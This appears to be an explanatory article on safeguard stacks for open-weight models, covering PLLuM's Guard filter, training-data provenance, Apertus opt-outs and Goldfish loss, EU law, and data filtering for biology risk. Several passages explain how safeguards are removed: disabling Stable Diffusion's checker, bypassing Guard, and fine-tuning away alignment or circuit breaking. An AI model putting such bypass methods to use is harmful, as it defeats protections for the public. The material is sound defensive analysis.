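# Layered safeguards for open foundation models: data governance, output filtering and output correction

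## Open models and the layers that protect them

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains once on broad data and that other people then adapt to many tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on foundation models. Some developers keep the model on their own servers and let customers send it requests. Others publish the model's weights (also called parameters), which are the numbers that training produced. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, retrain it or build it into a product, and the developer has little control over how they use it.

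Developers who publish a model's weights try to prevent harm with several layers of protection, together called a safeguard stack. They choose which texts go into the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and write software that checks what users send and what the model returns. The data rules and safety training shape the weights, so their effects are present in every downloaded copy. Open models are hard to protect mostly because the checking software is a separate program, which people who download the weights don't have to run.

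### Degrees of openness

The Center for Research on Foundation Models at Stanford coined the term "foundation model" in its report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). The report defines it as a model that is trained on broad data, usually without human labels, and can be adapted to a wide range of later tasks. The report also describes a safety risk of building many products on one model, since they all inherit its defects.

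People use "open source" loosely for almost any model they can download. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of these models are more accurately called open-weight, because their developers publish the weights but not the training code or datasets. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with a restrictive licence and only inference code, which is the code that runs a finished model. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and recipe, so an outsider could rebuild it from scratch. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) gives OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, as an example, and classes DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral's models as open-weight.

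The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has also defined open-source AI. Its definition requires weights, architecture, code and "sufficiently detailed data information", but not necessarily the data itself. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) credits this definition with keeping the comprehensive standards of traditional open source, whereas *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* places it a step below full openness. The second, stricter reading seems more useful for safeguards, because outsiders need the training data to properly check a developer's claim to have removed dangerous material from it.

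How people reach the model matters as much as what the developer publishes. In a hosted service, users see only the text they send and the text they get back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) says the hidden procedure in between may include pre-processing, one or more language models, and post-processing. A user who receives a refusal therefore cannot tell whether it came from the model or a filter. The same paper defines an open-weight model as one that gives the user the complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model works on), an account of the architecture, and enough code to compute every probability the model assigns. This user can get the raw output directly. The licence may forbid certain uses, but *Beyond the Binary* points out that developers often have limited means of enforcing such terms.

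### PLLuM

PLLuM (Polish Large Language Model) is a model family available both ways. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki et al., 2025) traces the idea to the end of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared and researchers in Wrocław found its Polish uneven and its knowledge of Polish culture thin. Wrocław University of Science and Technology then formed a consortium with five other institutions: the research institute NASK, the National Information Processing Institute, the University of Łódź, and the Polish Academy of Sciences' institutes of computer science and Slavic studies. The Ministry of Digital Affairs granted the funding in 2023. *Localizing AI Safety* (Seweryn, 2025) puts the budget at about 14.5 million złoty and the development period at eleven months, from January to December 2024. The grant was also meant to produce a prototype assistant that answers citizens' questions about public services.

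The first models came out in early 2025. The ministry published 18 versions, from small ones that run on a laptop to large ones that need several graphics cards, and the project also offers a free web chat service. According to Science in Poland's *NASK*, a news article about the project, users can run either size on their own machines without sending queries to anyone else. This improves privacy for users such as hospitals and ministries, but it also means that no one else can check the answers.

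In a November 2025 paper, Kocoń and colleagues present the project's safeguards as one Responsible AI framework that combines strict data governance with a "hybrid module for output correction and safety filtering". The project's data governance relies on provenance, the record of where each training text came from and on what terms the project may use it. The module is hybrid because it uses both fixed rules and trained classifiers.

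The PLLuM paper calls its model family fully open-source and discloses a great deal about how the consortium built the models. By a stricter definition, all six chat models it lists are open-weight, because they start from weights released by Meta or Mistral, and neither company published the data used to train them. PLLuM's data rules cover the texts that the consortium added, but not the earlier training data, whose effects the chat models inherit.

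### One request through a complete stack

PLLuM's filtering software, Guard, is a proxy, a server that passes messages in both directions between the user and the model. Suppose a town hall runs an assistant on a PLLuM model behind Guard. A resident asks for help with a letter of complaint about his neighbour and types in the neighbour's full name and telephone number.

His message reaches Guard before it reaches the model. A rule filter can check the text for fixed words and patterns, such as slurs or phrases used to bypass a model's safety training. A guard model, a separate classifier, can label the whole prompt safe or unsafe. Guard also looks for personal data and replaces the name and the number with neutral placeholders. If the resident had asked how to poison the neighbour's dog, Guard could have stopped the request.

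A complaint letter is harmless, so the prompt goes on to the model. The model has had safety alignment, which is training that teaches it to refuse or answer safely without help from outside software. For PLLuM, this training used human judgments of which of several answers was better. If the prompt check had missed the question about the dog, the model should have declined it.

The model writes the letter, but one sentence in it is a threat. The answer goes to Guard instead of straight to the resident, so the threat can still be stopped. Guard checks prompts and answers independently. A prompt check alone would have let the threat through, because nothing was wrong with the request.

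At this point Guard could discard the letter and send a standard refusal, but the resident would lose a page of useful text over one bad line. Guard can instead send the model an internal instruction to rewrite or remove the offending passage, then run its checks again on the new version. This correction step works only while Guard still holds the complete answer. If the revised letter passes, Guard delivers it, and the resident never learns that an earlier draft existed.

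### Which layers a download contains

For the resident, all of this is one service. A programmer who downloads the same chat model gets only part of it.

| Layer | Where it sits | What comes with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data rules and data filtering | In the weights, through what the model did and did not learn | The effect of the developer's choices |
| Safety alignment | In the weights | The trained behaviour, until someone retrains the model |
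| Prompt check | Separate software | Nothing |
| Output check | Separate software | Nothing |
| Correction step | Separate software that calls the model a second time | The model's ability to rewrite, but nothing that asks it to |

The layers in the weights work without the user's cooperation, but anyone who holds the weights can undo them by training the model further or editing the weights directly. Researchers call a safeguard's ability to survive such changes tamper resistance. A user can remove Guard without tampering with the weights. Kocoń and colleagues built it to accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's servers, so existing programs can connect to it without any change to their code. For the same reason, these programs will need few or no changes to bypass it.

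The outer layers are still useful for open models. The town hall wants its assistant to behave, and so would most schools, companies and public offices that put a downloaded model in front of the public. A published filter saves them from having to build one. But the outer layers don't stop someone who downloads the weights to get harmful answers. Only the data and the alignment protect against that person, so a developer has to know how the model behaves without the outer layers before deciding to release it.

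### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which produces pictures from written descriptions, for anyone to download. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announced a safety classifier, "included by default in the overall software package", to remove outputs "that may not be desired by the model user", and added that users could readily adjust its parameters. The filter was never much of an obstacle to people who wanted those outputs, and for them the company relied on a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use.

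In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert proposed a description of the checker for the model's documentation page on Hugging Face, which hosts the weights. According to this description, the checker compares each finished image with a fixed set of not-safe-for-work concepts, using a hand-set weight for each, and its makers kept the concepts hidden to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

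That secrecy could help on a hosted service, where a user has to get a picture past a working filter, but it does nothing on a private computer, where the user can turn the filter off. The checker sits in its own folder, apart from the network that makes the images. *Load pipelines*, a guide to Hugging Face's Diffusers software, explains that users can disable it by setting the safety checker to "None" when they load the model. The software then prints a warning in which Hugging Face reminds the user of the licence, asks them not to expose unfiltered results in services open to the public, and strongly recommends keeping the filter on in all public-facing uses, but it still makes the pictures. Hugging Face evidently had the same division between the town hall and the lone downloader in mind, with the checker meant for people who run services and optional for everyone else.

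### Measuring a stack

Four numbers recur in tests of safeguards. In an invented example, a developer sends 100 harmful and 400 harmless prompts to a model that has an output filter but no correction step. For simplicity, the example assumes that the model either refuses a harmful prompt or gives a harmful answer, that all its answers to harmless prompts are harmless, and that the filter blocks whatever it flags and never flags a refusal.

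| Outcome | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | 70 | 8 |
| The model answers and the filter blocks the answer | 24 | 12 |
| The model answers and the answer reaches the user | 6 | 380 |
| Total | 100 | 400 |

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that produce a harmful answer. Here it is 6 out of 100, or 6%. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses or the filter blocks. Here the model refuses 8 out of 400 and the filter blocks another 12, for a rate of 5%. Both rates are for the model and filter together. If someone downloads the model and runs it without the filter, the attack success rate rises to 30% and the false refusal rate falls to 2%.

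Recall and precision describe the filter alone. Recall is the share of harmful answers that the filter flags. The model gave 30 harmful answers and the filter caught 24, so recall is 80%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful. The filter flagged 36 answers, and 24 of them were harmful, so precision is 67%.

The attack success rate with the filter equals the rate without it multiplied by the share of harmful answers the filter misses, which is one minus its recall: 0.30 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.06. This calculation is correct only because the recall was measured on this model's answers to these prompts. If a developer uses a recall figure measured on other texts, the actual attack success rate may be very different from the calculated one.

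Precision can also mislead, because it depends on the mix of prompts, and real users send a far smaller share of harmful requests than a test set contains. If the 100 harmful prompts stay the same but the harmless ones increase from 400 to 10,000, a filter that still blocks answers to 3% of harmless prompts will block 300 harmless answers along with the 24 harmful ones. Precision drops from 67% to about 7%, even though the filter hasn't changed and recall is still 80%.

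An attack success rate also means little without a false refusal rate. Seweryn illustrates this with a model that refuses requests for help with an email about moving a meeting, for a fake identity card, and for an explanation of photosynthesis. Its attack success rate is a perfect 0%, but the model is useless. Seweryn gives its false refusal rate as 66%, counting two wrong refusals out of three prompts. Counted over only the two harmless prompts, as in the table above, the rate is 100%.

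Kocoń and colleagues print a column headed "FRR", for false rejection rate, which records how often a judge model rated a model's answers as good as, or better than, a set of reference answers on false rejection. One PLLuM model's 1.000 is therefore the best possible score, although the label suggests that the model refused every harmless question.

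## Setting provenance rules for the training data

Copyright covers most of the text that a language model could learn from, so a developer needs a legal ground for using each text and a lasting record of that ground. The default can be to exclude a text unless someone has given permission, or to include it unless someone has objected. This choice largely determines how much text is left to train on. PLLuM's open models were trained under the first default, and Apertus, a family of fully open models from Switzerland, was trained mostly under the second.

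### PLLuM's two legal tracks

NASK, one of the institutes in the PLLuM consortium, commissioned a legal analysis of which texts the project could use. As Kocoń and colleagues describe it, the analysis starts from the Polish Copyright Act of 1994, which leaves some texts free for any purpose, including statutes and their official drafts, government documents, patent specifications and simple press releases. Most other works become free seventy years after the author's death. For works still in copyright, the analysis sets out one list of rules for scientific research and a stricter one for models the public can use.

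The research rules are based on an exception that lets universities and research institutes use published works without asking the authors. They may not use the works commercially and must keep the texts within a closed group of identified researchers, for instance behind a login. They can copy a "minor" work whole, but only a fragment of a major one. Polish law defines neither term. German law caps a fragment at 15% of the work, whereas Kocoń and colleagues write that in Poland 10% and 90% could both qualify. They would prefer individual review of unclear cases, but concede that this may not be feasible in a project as large as PLLuM. Crediting every author is equally impractical, so under the analysis an up-to-date internal database of the works is acceptable proof of compliance.

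The research exception doesn't cover open models. For these, the project can use a protected work only if the rights holder has granted a licence that names the permitted uses, or if the work has an open licence, such as a Creative Commons licence, and someone has checked its conditions for that work. The consortium approached more than fifty publishers, professional associations and institutions to seek agreements. Its members also declared to the Ministry of Digital Affairs that their use of works would not infringe anyone's rights.

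A project that wants to train an open model on text collected under the research exception has to get new permission, because the exception covers only the research use. For example, if a linguist in Łódź has lawfully collected a newspaper's articles for research, using those copies to train a model that any company can download is a different use, and the newspaper may refuse it or charge for it. According to the analysis, most licences will probably also be limited in time, so someone has to keep track of when they end. By then, people may have downloaded the model's weights, and nobody can recall them.

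The strict list reflects Polish law as it stood in early 2024. That February, a draft amendment to the Copyright Act would have banned text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text, for building generative AI. The version that went to parliament dropped the ban, but the analysis still treated the outcome as uncertain. Parliament passed the amendment in July, and since September 2024 Polish law has had a general exception for text and data mining, which applies unless the rights holder has reserved the right. This came too late for PLLuM, which did its main training between June and September. A Polish developer starting now could argue for including texts by default, though lawyers disagree about how much of generative training the exception covers.

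The consortium also published models it had trained on the research texts, under a licence that forbids commercial use. This is hard to reconcile with the rule about a closed circle of researchers and with the paper's description of the research corpus as meant for internal use. The analysis offers the possible defence that the aim is to produce patterns and correlations, which copyright doesn't protect, and not to give the public access to the works. But that defence holds only as long as the model can't reproduce the works.

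### Records and data stewards

The consortium designed its metadata schema before it began collecting documents. Texts arrive in batches, each with a header file. The header must give the contributing institution, language, text type, version and level of cleaning. Two more required fields record the legal decision on whether the batch is public or internal, one for use in a published corpus and the other for use in a public model. It makes sense to keep these separate, since a publisher may let a model learn from its books without letting the project republish them.

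The licence field is optional, however, both for the batch and for each text in it. So are the web address, the publisher and the author. A batch can therefore pass with a flag marking it as public but no stated reason, although anyone who has to defend the decision later will need the reason more than the flag. The project may well keep its agreements in other files, but the schema doesn't require links to them. It would be safer to require the legal ground for every text and the end date of any permission.

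Data stewards, the staff who manage the corpus, run the checks. A consortium member first registers a dataset it wants to add. The stewards gather technical and legal information about it, and a committee of stewards and AI ethics experts decides whether the project may acquire it. For a website, the stewards check the licence and any limits on automated copying. Some Polish publishers state their limits explicitly. Ringier Axel Springer Polska's terms, for example, prohibit collecting its content to train AI without prior written consent.

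If the committee agrees, the member downloads a sample and a program checks it against the schema. The member goes on to the full dataset only if its legal and technical status hasn't changed in the meantime. The program then checks the complete files, sets aside any with errors and emails the people responsible. Finally, reviewers verify the declared rights by hand, often by looking at the source's domain or publisher. Checking the domain is of limited use because it shows who runs a website, not who wrote the texts on it.

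Similar rules apply to the smaller datasets that teach the model to follow instructions and to prefer some answers over others. The consortium used public instruction datasets only if they had permissive licences, and it avoided generating examples with models that had restrictive licences. It tried preference data with mixed licences in early experiments, but kept only the legally compliant sources for the final training set.

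### What the stricter rules cost PLLuM

The consortium publishes its models on Hugging Face as CYFRAGOVPL. According to the documentation page for one of them, CYFRAGOVPL's *PLLuM-12B-chat-2412*, the models with fully open licences were trained on about 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Polish text, "due to copyright considerations", and the non-commercial models on about 150 billion. By these figures, the stricter rules removed four-fifths of the Polish text.

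The 18 released models fall into three groups of six:

| Models | Starting weights | Polish text | Licence | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLLuM-12B and PLLuM-8x7B | Mistral | About 30 billion tokens | Apache 2.0 | Allowed |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B and Llama-PLLuM-70B | Meta | About 30 billion tokens | Llama 3.1 | Allowed on Meta's terms |
| PLLuM-12B-nc and PLLuM-8x7B-nc | Mistral | About 150 billion tokens | CC-BY-NC-4.0 | Forbidden |

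The rules may have removed more text than this, because the project's figures disagree. The same documentation page also gives the open share as 28 billion tokens. Kocoń and colleagues give about 30 billion in one passage and 8 billion in another, while their table of the corpus lists 5.0 billion for the legally vetted part. They give the size of the full corpus as 140 billion in some places and 180 billion in another. If the table is right, the rules removed about 96% of the text. The paper calls the legal categories provisional, which may explain part of the disagreement, but a project with such careful rules should be able to state how much text passed them.

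The loss in quality looks much smaller. The consortium ranked models by their average score on 59 tasks, most of them in Polish. The non-commercial 12B instruction model scored 0.659 and its open counterpart 0.656. The corresponding 8x7B chat models scored 0.664 and 0.642. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, Mistral's own model from the same family as PLLuM-12B, scored only 0.403. The open models kept most of the improvement over Mistral's version, although some of it must come from the Polish instruction data, which both tracks shared.

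Neither pair is a clean comparison. The open 12B model received a final round of training on selected high-quality text, which the consortium found to raise scores considerably, and the table of base models lists no such round for the non-commercial one. The smaller corpus may therefore have lowered the score by more than 0.003. Neither 8x7B base model had that round, but the paper's list of instruction models says the Apache-licensed 8x7B version was built on the *non-commercial* base. This may be a typing error. If it isn't, a model that companies can use freely was trained on texts that the project had cleared only for research. A developer needs to record which model each new model was built on, because otherwise even careful records of the texts may not show what the finished model was trained on.

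### Opt-outs applied to old crawls

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre built Apertus from scratch, so their rules apply to all of its training data, whereas PLLuM starts from another developer's weights. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which comes in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens, about a hundred times as many as in PLLuM's entire Polish corpus. It could not have asked the owners of so much text for permission, so it started with openly available web pages and removed the content of owners who had objected.

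Website owners usually object through robots.txt, a small public file that specifies which pages automated programs may fetch. A training corpus often combines web crawls from many years, and developers who respect robots.txt tend to apply only the version in place on the day of each crawl. If a newspaper first blocked AI crawlers in 2024, its pages from a 2015 crawl would stay in the corpus.

The Apertus team applied the objections retroactively. It ranked web domains by how much text they contributed and took the top million for English and the top million for other languages. It then fetched each site's robots.txt as of January 2025, looked for blocks on a list of AI crawlers, and removed the blocked content from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. This reduced the English tokens by about 8% and the multilingual tokens by about 4%.

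These losses are small partly because the team treated the lack of an opt-out as consent. It kept the text of sites that had gone offline or had no robots.txt, and it didn't look up sites below the top million. The method also relies on the wrong person's choice in some cases, because a novelist whose book someone has copied onto a forum can't edit the forum's robots.txt.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe the result as "permissive content", but that label is too generous because a page that doesn't block crawlers doesn't necessarily have a permissive licence. PLLuM's open track would have excluded most of it. The Apertus team was stricter with other kinds of data. It took programming code from collections with permissive licences and removed non-permissive datasets from the later training that turns the model into an assistant.

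### Allow-lists and exclusion lists for images

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes Apertus 1.5, which can also take in images and sound. The team kept the retroactive rule and applied it to MINT-1T, a very large collection of web pages with their pictures, by using the exclusion rule from the text pipeline. This rule removes only domains known to have objected, and it discards roughly 2% of the collection. An allow-list that admitted only pages from domains in the team's existing robots.txt database would have discarded roughly 96%.

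The gap comes almost entirely from sites the team had no information about. The team had built its database for text, and well over 90% of MINT-1T came from domains outside it. The 2% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many owners mind having their pictures used. Fetching robots.txt for the missing domains that are still online would shrink the unknown part and give either rule a better basis.

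Even the exclusion rule is unworkable for some image datasets, because they record only the address of the server that hosts a picture or the name of another dataset it came from. Xu and colleagues don't treat the hosting company as the owner and instead report that filtering by domain isn't technically available for these datasets. This is honest, but it gives the owners no way to opt out.

The second check is on licences. For each new source, the team reviews its origin, version, declared licence and any smaller datasets it contains. Medical and satellite collections often combine material on different terms, so the team selects approved parts instead of relying on the licence for the whole collection. It excludes data licensed only for non-commercial or research use, as well as share-alike data, which requires adapted versions to be shared under the same terms. This rule would exclude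 all the texts that PLLuM cleared only for research. The team also publishes a list of its sources with their versions and licences, so outsiders can check individual decisions.

### Personal data and memorised text

A text can be lawful to use and still contain something that the model shouldn't repeat. Apertus 1.0's cleaning software replaces email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers with markers that show what kind of item was there. It finds these items by matching patterns, so names and home addresses stay in because they have no regular form. The team didn't apply the patterns to mathematical text or code, where they produced too many false matches.

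The other precaution is in the training itself. A model normally learns by predicting each token from the ones before it, and after enough repetitions it may be able to recite a passage word for word. Apertus uses a variant called Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the calculation:

L(θ) = −(1/|G|) × Σᵢ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token in a passage, and P is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to that token given the earlier ones. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts toward L and 0 if training ignores it, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. Training lowers L, which makes the counted tokens more likely but doesn't train the model to predict the ignored ones.

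Apertus's training ignores 2% of tokens, or about 0.3 trillion out of 15 trillion. The software chooses them by applying a hash, a calculation that always gives the same result for the same input, to the preceding 50 tokens, so training ignores the same tokens in every exact copy of a passage. In a 500-token passage, it ignores about ten. If the model had a 50% chance of guessing each ignored token correctly, it would reproduce the whole passage without a mistake about once in a thousand attempts.

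To test the method, Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, in the training data between 1 and 128 times each. They then gave the trained models the opening of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens generated with the original. They scored the match with Rouge-L, the share of the original that reappears in the same order, though not necessarily consecutively. The 70B model averaged 0.178 on passages absent from its training data and 0.188 on passages that appeared there 128 times. Longer openings, of up to 5,000 tokens, made no real difference.

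At first, the models always chose the most likely next token and often fell into repetitive loops, which would score badly against any original. The team therefore repeated the test with some randomness in token choice. The answers became about as varied as real prose, and the scores were still 0.175 for unseen passages and 0.180 for the most repeated. This is strong evidence that the released models don't recite the planted texts, but weaker evidence of how much Goldfish loss contributed, since the team didn't train a second 70B model without it for comparison.

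The method failed on famous works. Of 10,672 planted passages, 22 scored 0.7 or more, all from texts such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web has many copies of these texts, with different line breaks and spacing. A single changed token can change the hash, so the gaps fall in different places in different copies, and together the copies expose the model to every word.

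These works are out of copyright, but the same thing would presumably happen with a hit song or a news story that hundreds of sites have copied with small changes. The owners of such texts have the most reason to complain. Removing near-duplicates before training should help. PLLuM's cleaning software groups documents that overlap heavily and keeps one from each group, but it could still miss a song quoted in many otherwise different pages.

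Apertus 1.5 keeps Goldfish loss and extends it to images and sound in the training stage where the model learns to predict them. Unlike Guard, this protection is in the weights, so it comes with every download. Someone could still train a downloaded model to recite a particular book, but they would need to have the book already.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, a category that includes most large language models. Article 53 requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including identifying and respecting rights holders' reservations against text and data mining. It also requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, following a template from the EU's AI Office.

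Providers of open models must also have a copyright policy and publish the summary. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 don't count a licence as "free and open-source" if it forbids commercial use, so PLLuM's non-commercial models wouldn't qualify even for this partial exemption.

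The duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Apertus 1.0 came out in September 2025, after the duties began, and according to Xu and colleagues its release included documentation that follows the EU template.

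The PLLuM consortium may not count as a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies an existing model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model of fixed size, computing power grows roughly in line with the number of training tokens. PLLuM added at most 180 billion Polish tokens, plus some in other languages, to models that had probably been trained on trillions, so it likely used well under a third. The duties would then stay with Mistral and Meta. If the consortium does count as a provider, the later deadline would apply because its first models appeared in early 2025.

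The summary is much less detailed than a record like PLLuM's metadata. In the template, providers list the main datasets and the most important web domains and describe their measures for respecting opt-outs, but they don't have to list individual works. They report sizes in broad bands, and PLLuM's conflicting figures of 5, 8 and 30 billion tokens would probably all fall into the same band. A rights holder can use the summary to find out whether a large website is in the corpus, but usually not whether a particular article is.

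The Act also has no equivalent of Apertus's retroactive rule. It requires providers to respect reservations, but doesn't specify what should happen to an old copy when the owner objects years after the crawl. Providers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Its copyright chapter includes commitments to follow robots.txt when crawling and to reduce the risk that models reproduce protected works. Goldfish loss is one way to reduce that risk.

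### Lawful sources and harmful answers

These rules apply regardless of a text's content. Polish law allows any use of patent specifications, so a patent that explains how to make a toxic chemical would pass both of PLLuM's legal tracks, while a children's novel still in copyright would need a licence for the open track. It is therefore fair to object that lawful provenance is a weak indicator of whether a model's answers will be harmful.

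PLLuM's tests support the objection. Before safety alignment, the two non-commercial instruction models tested gave harmful answers to 78% and 71% of harmful prompts. The two Llama-based models, whose Polish training data was limited to the legally stricter set, did so for 79% and 71%. The two pairs started from different companies' weights, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but there is no sign that the legally stricter data made the models safer. Training on human preferences reduced the rate to about 1% for all four.

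Apertus has a much more complete claim to lawful data, but its safety results are unremarkable. On HarmBench, a standard set of requests for help with things like cybercrime and chemical weapons, Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that the Apertus assistants did worse than most other fully open models and about as well as open-weight ones. The team had deliberately not trained them to resist attempts to bypass their safety training, reasoning that anyone can remove such training from an open model and that deployers should add their own safeguards. The HarmBench result reflects that decision as well as the data. For version 1.5, the team reviewed image licences closely but mostly relied on the datasets' publishers to filter out harmful images.

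A model that recites a novel or gives out a stranger's bank details has produced a harmful answer, and the rules on memorised text and personal data address these harms. The objection goes too far if it treats copying and privacy as something other than harm.

Provenance records also make it easier to find texts with unwanted content. PLLuM's collectors left out biased and propagandistic texts, particularly from Belarus and Russia, which are far easier to identify when each text is recorded with its publisher and web address. Outsiders can search Apertus's training data in the same way because its team has published the sources and the software that rebuilds the corpus. If someone finds that the model gives too much information about a dangerous subject, they can look for the training documents that the information came from. Nobody outside Meta or Mistral can do that for the data used to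 train the models PLLuM was built on.

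## Filtering harmful material out of the training data

Copyright checks don't catch harmful content, so some developers also screen training texts for it. They remove toxic text, such as insults and slurs, because a model trained on it tends to produce more of it. They also remove technical material that could help someone cause serious harm, especially with biological or chemical weapons.

Further training can undo an open-weight model's safety alignment. Filtering is harder to undo because, if the model never learned the harmful material, an attacker has to find the missing texts and train the model on them. For this reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes filtering as one of the most durable defences currently available, though it advises developers not to rely on it alone.

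A developer has to train a model from scratch to get the full benefit, so PLLuM could have had only part of it.

*gpt oss*, the documentation for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, reports that the company filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing filters from GPT-4o, a closed model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a study of how dangerous someone could make the same models, adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half. Other developers filter less specifically. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the team behind the language model Beam removed sexual content and personal data, and deferred filters for individual harms to future work.

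Such accounts are hard to evaluate. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) say that the leading developers who mention filtering don't specify precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. O'Brien works at EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and Casper at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Their team trained several models from scratch with different filters, compared them with an unfiltered one and published them all.

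### A word list and a classifier

The training data for *Deep Ignorance* included about 410 million web documents. A classifier can judge a document's subject fairly well, but running one on every document takes a lot of compute. *Deep Ignorance* therefore first checked the documents against a word list, which an ordinary processor can do quickly, and used a classifier only on those the list flagged.

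To make the list, the team had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on subjects relevant to biological weapons. The model then rechecked the terms and dropped those unrelated to biological risk. The final list has 6,178 terms, and the filter flags any document that contains at least two of them. The terms include "filoviruses", the family that Ebola belongs to, but also "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", so the filter also flags a lot of ordinary medical text.

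In a test that included web pages, the list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. About a third of the test documents were on the target subjects. That share is surely far higher than on the web, so the list's precision on the web must have been much lower.

The second stage is ModernBERT-Large, a small text classifier that the team trained on about 198,000 examples. These included biology papers, versions of those papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, and web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier estimates the probability that a document is dangerous and clears the document only if that probability is below about 1%. Building both stages and running them on all the data takes less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

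Training consisted of a main stage on 500 billion tokens of web text and a final stage on 50 billion tokens with more scientific text and instructions. The "strong" filter used only the word list and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42% in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage. The "weak" filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared, which lowered the share removed to 4.96%.

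Most of what the strong filter removed was probably harmless. In another version, the team raised the classifier's cut-off to 50%, and the two stages together removed only 0.94% of main-stage documents. The classifier therefore rated about eight in nine of the documents the list had flagged as more likely harmless than dangerous.

### Effects on dangerous and general knowledge

All the models have 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues tested them on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Many of the questions are easy to guess, and always picking the longest answer gets 46% right. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also made a completion test, in which the model doesn't see the options and the team checks which of the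 four answers it rates as most likely. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

| Filter in the main stage | Filter in the final stage | Multiple choice | Completion | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list (strong) | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list (weak) | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

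Filtering brought the completion scores down to about the level of guessing. The multiple-choice scores stayed about ten points above that level, perhaps because a model can rule out some options without knowing the subject.

The last column is an average of four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The weak filter's apparent gain comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the weak filter made no difference and the strong filter lowered the score by 1.7 points. O'Brien and colleagues report no degradation of unrelated abilities, which seems about right for the weak filter and slightly too favorable for the strong one.

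The unfiltered model was weak in the subject. Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger, scores 65% on the same multiple-choice questions. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a mediocre model from learning a subject, but a developer with a much better model would have to repeat the experiment to find out whether filtering works there too.

### Retraining the filtered models

The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, which developers apply after the main training. Circuit breaking adds small sets of trainable weights to several layers of the model and trains them on both harmless and dangerous text. On harmless text, the weights learn to leave the model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) unchanged. On dangerous text, they learn to push the activations in a direction unrelated to the original one, so that later layers can't use them. Some versions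 also had latent adversarial training, in which an algorithm alters the activations to bring out dangerous answers and the model learns to resist.

Before any attack, the methods performed about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and filtering on the completion test. A larger difference appeared under fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts. The team fine-tuned each model on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, where a step is one update of the weights. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models protected only by circuit breaking.

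Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, while the filtered models still lacked the biology knowledge. A company that adapts a downloaded model to its own documents could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident, but is unlikely to undo filtering that way.

Ten thousand steps are not expensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who already had the texts could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100 in computing costs. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect obtaining the texts to be the main obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker would need to spend less, because that sum also paid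 for writing the questions, but dangerous texts may be harder to find than the harmless substitutes used in WMDP. Nobody has measured which of these two effects is larger.

### Information supplied in the prompt

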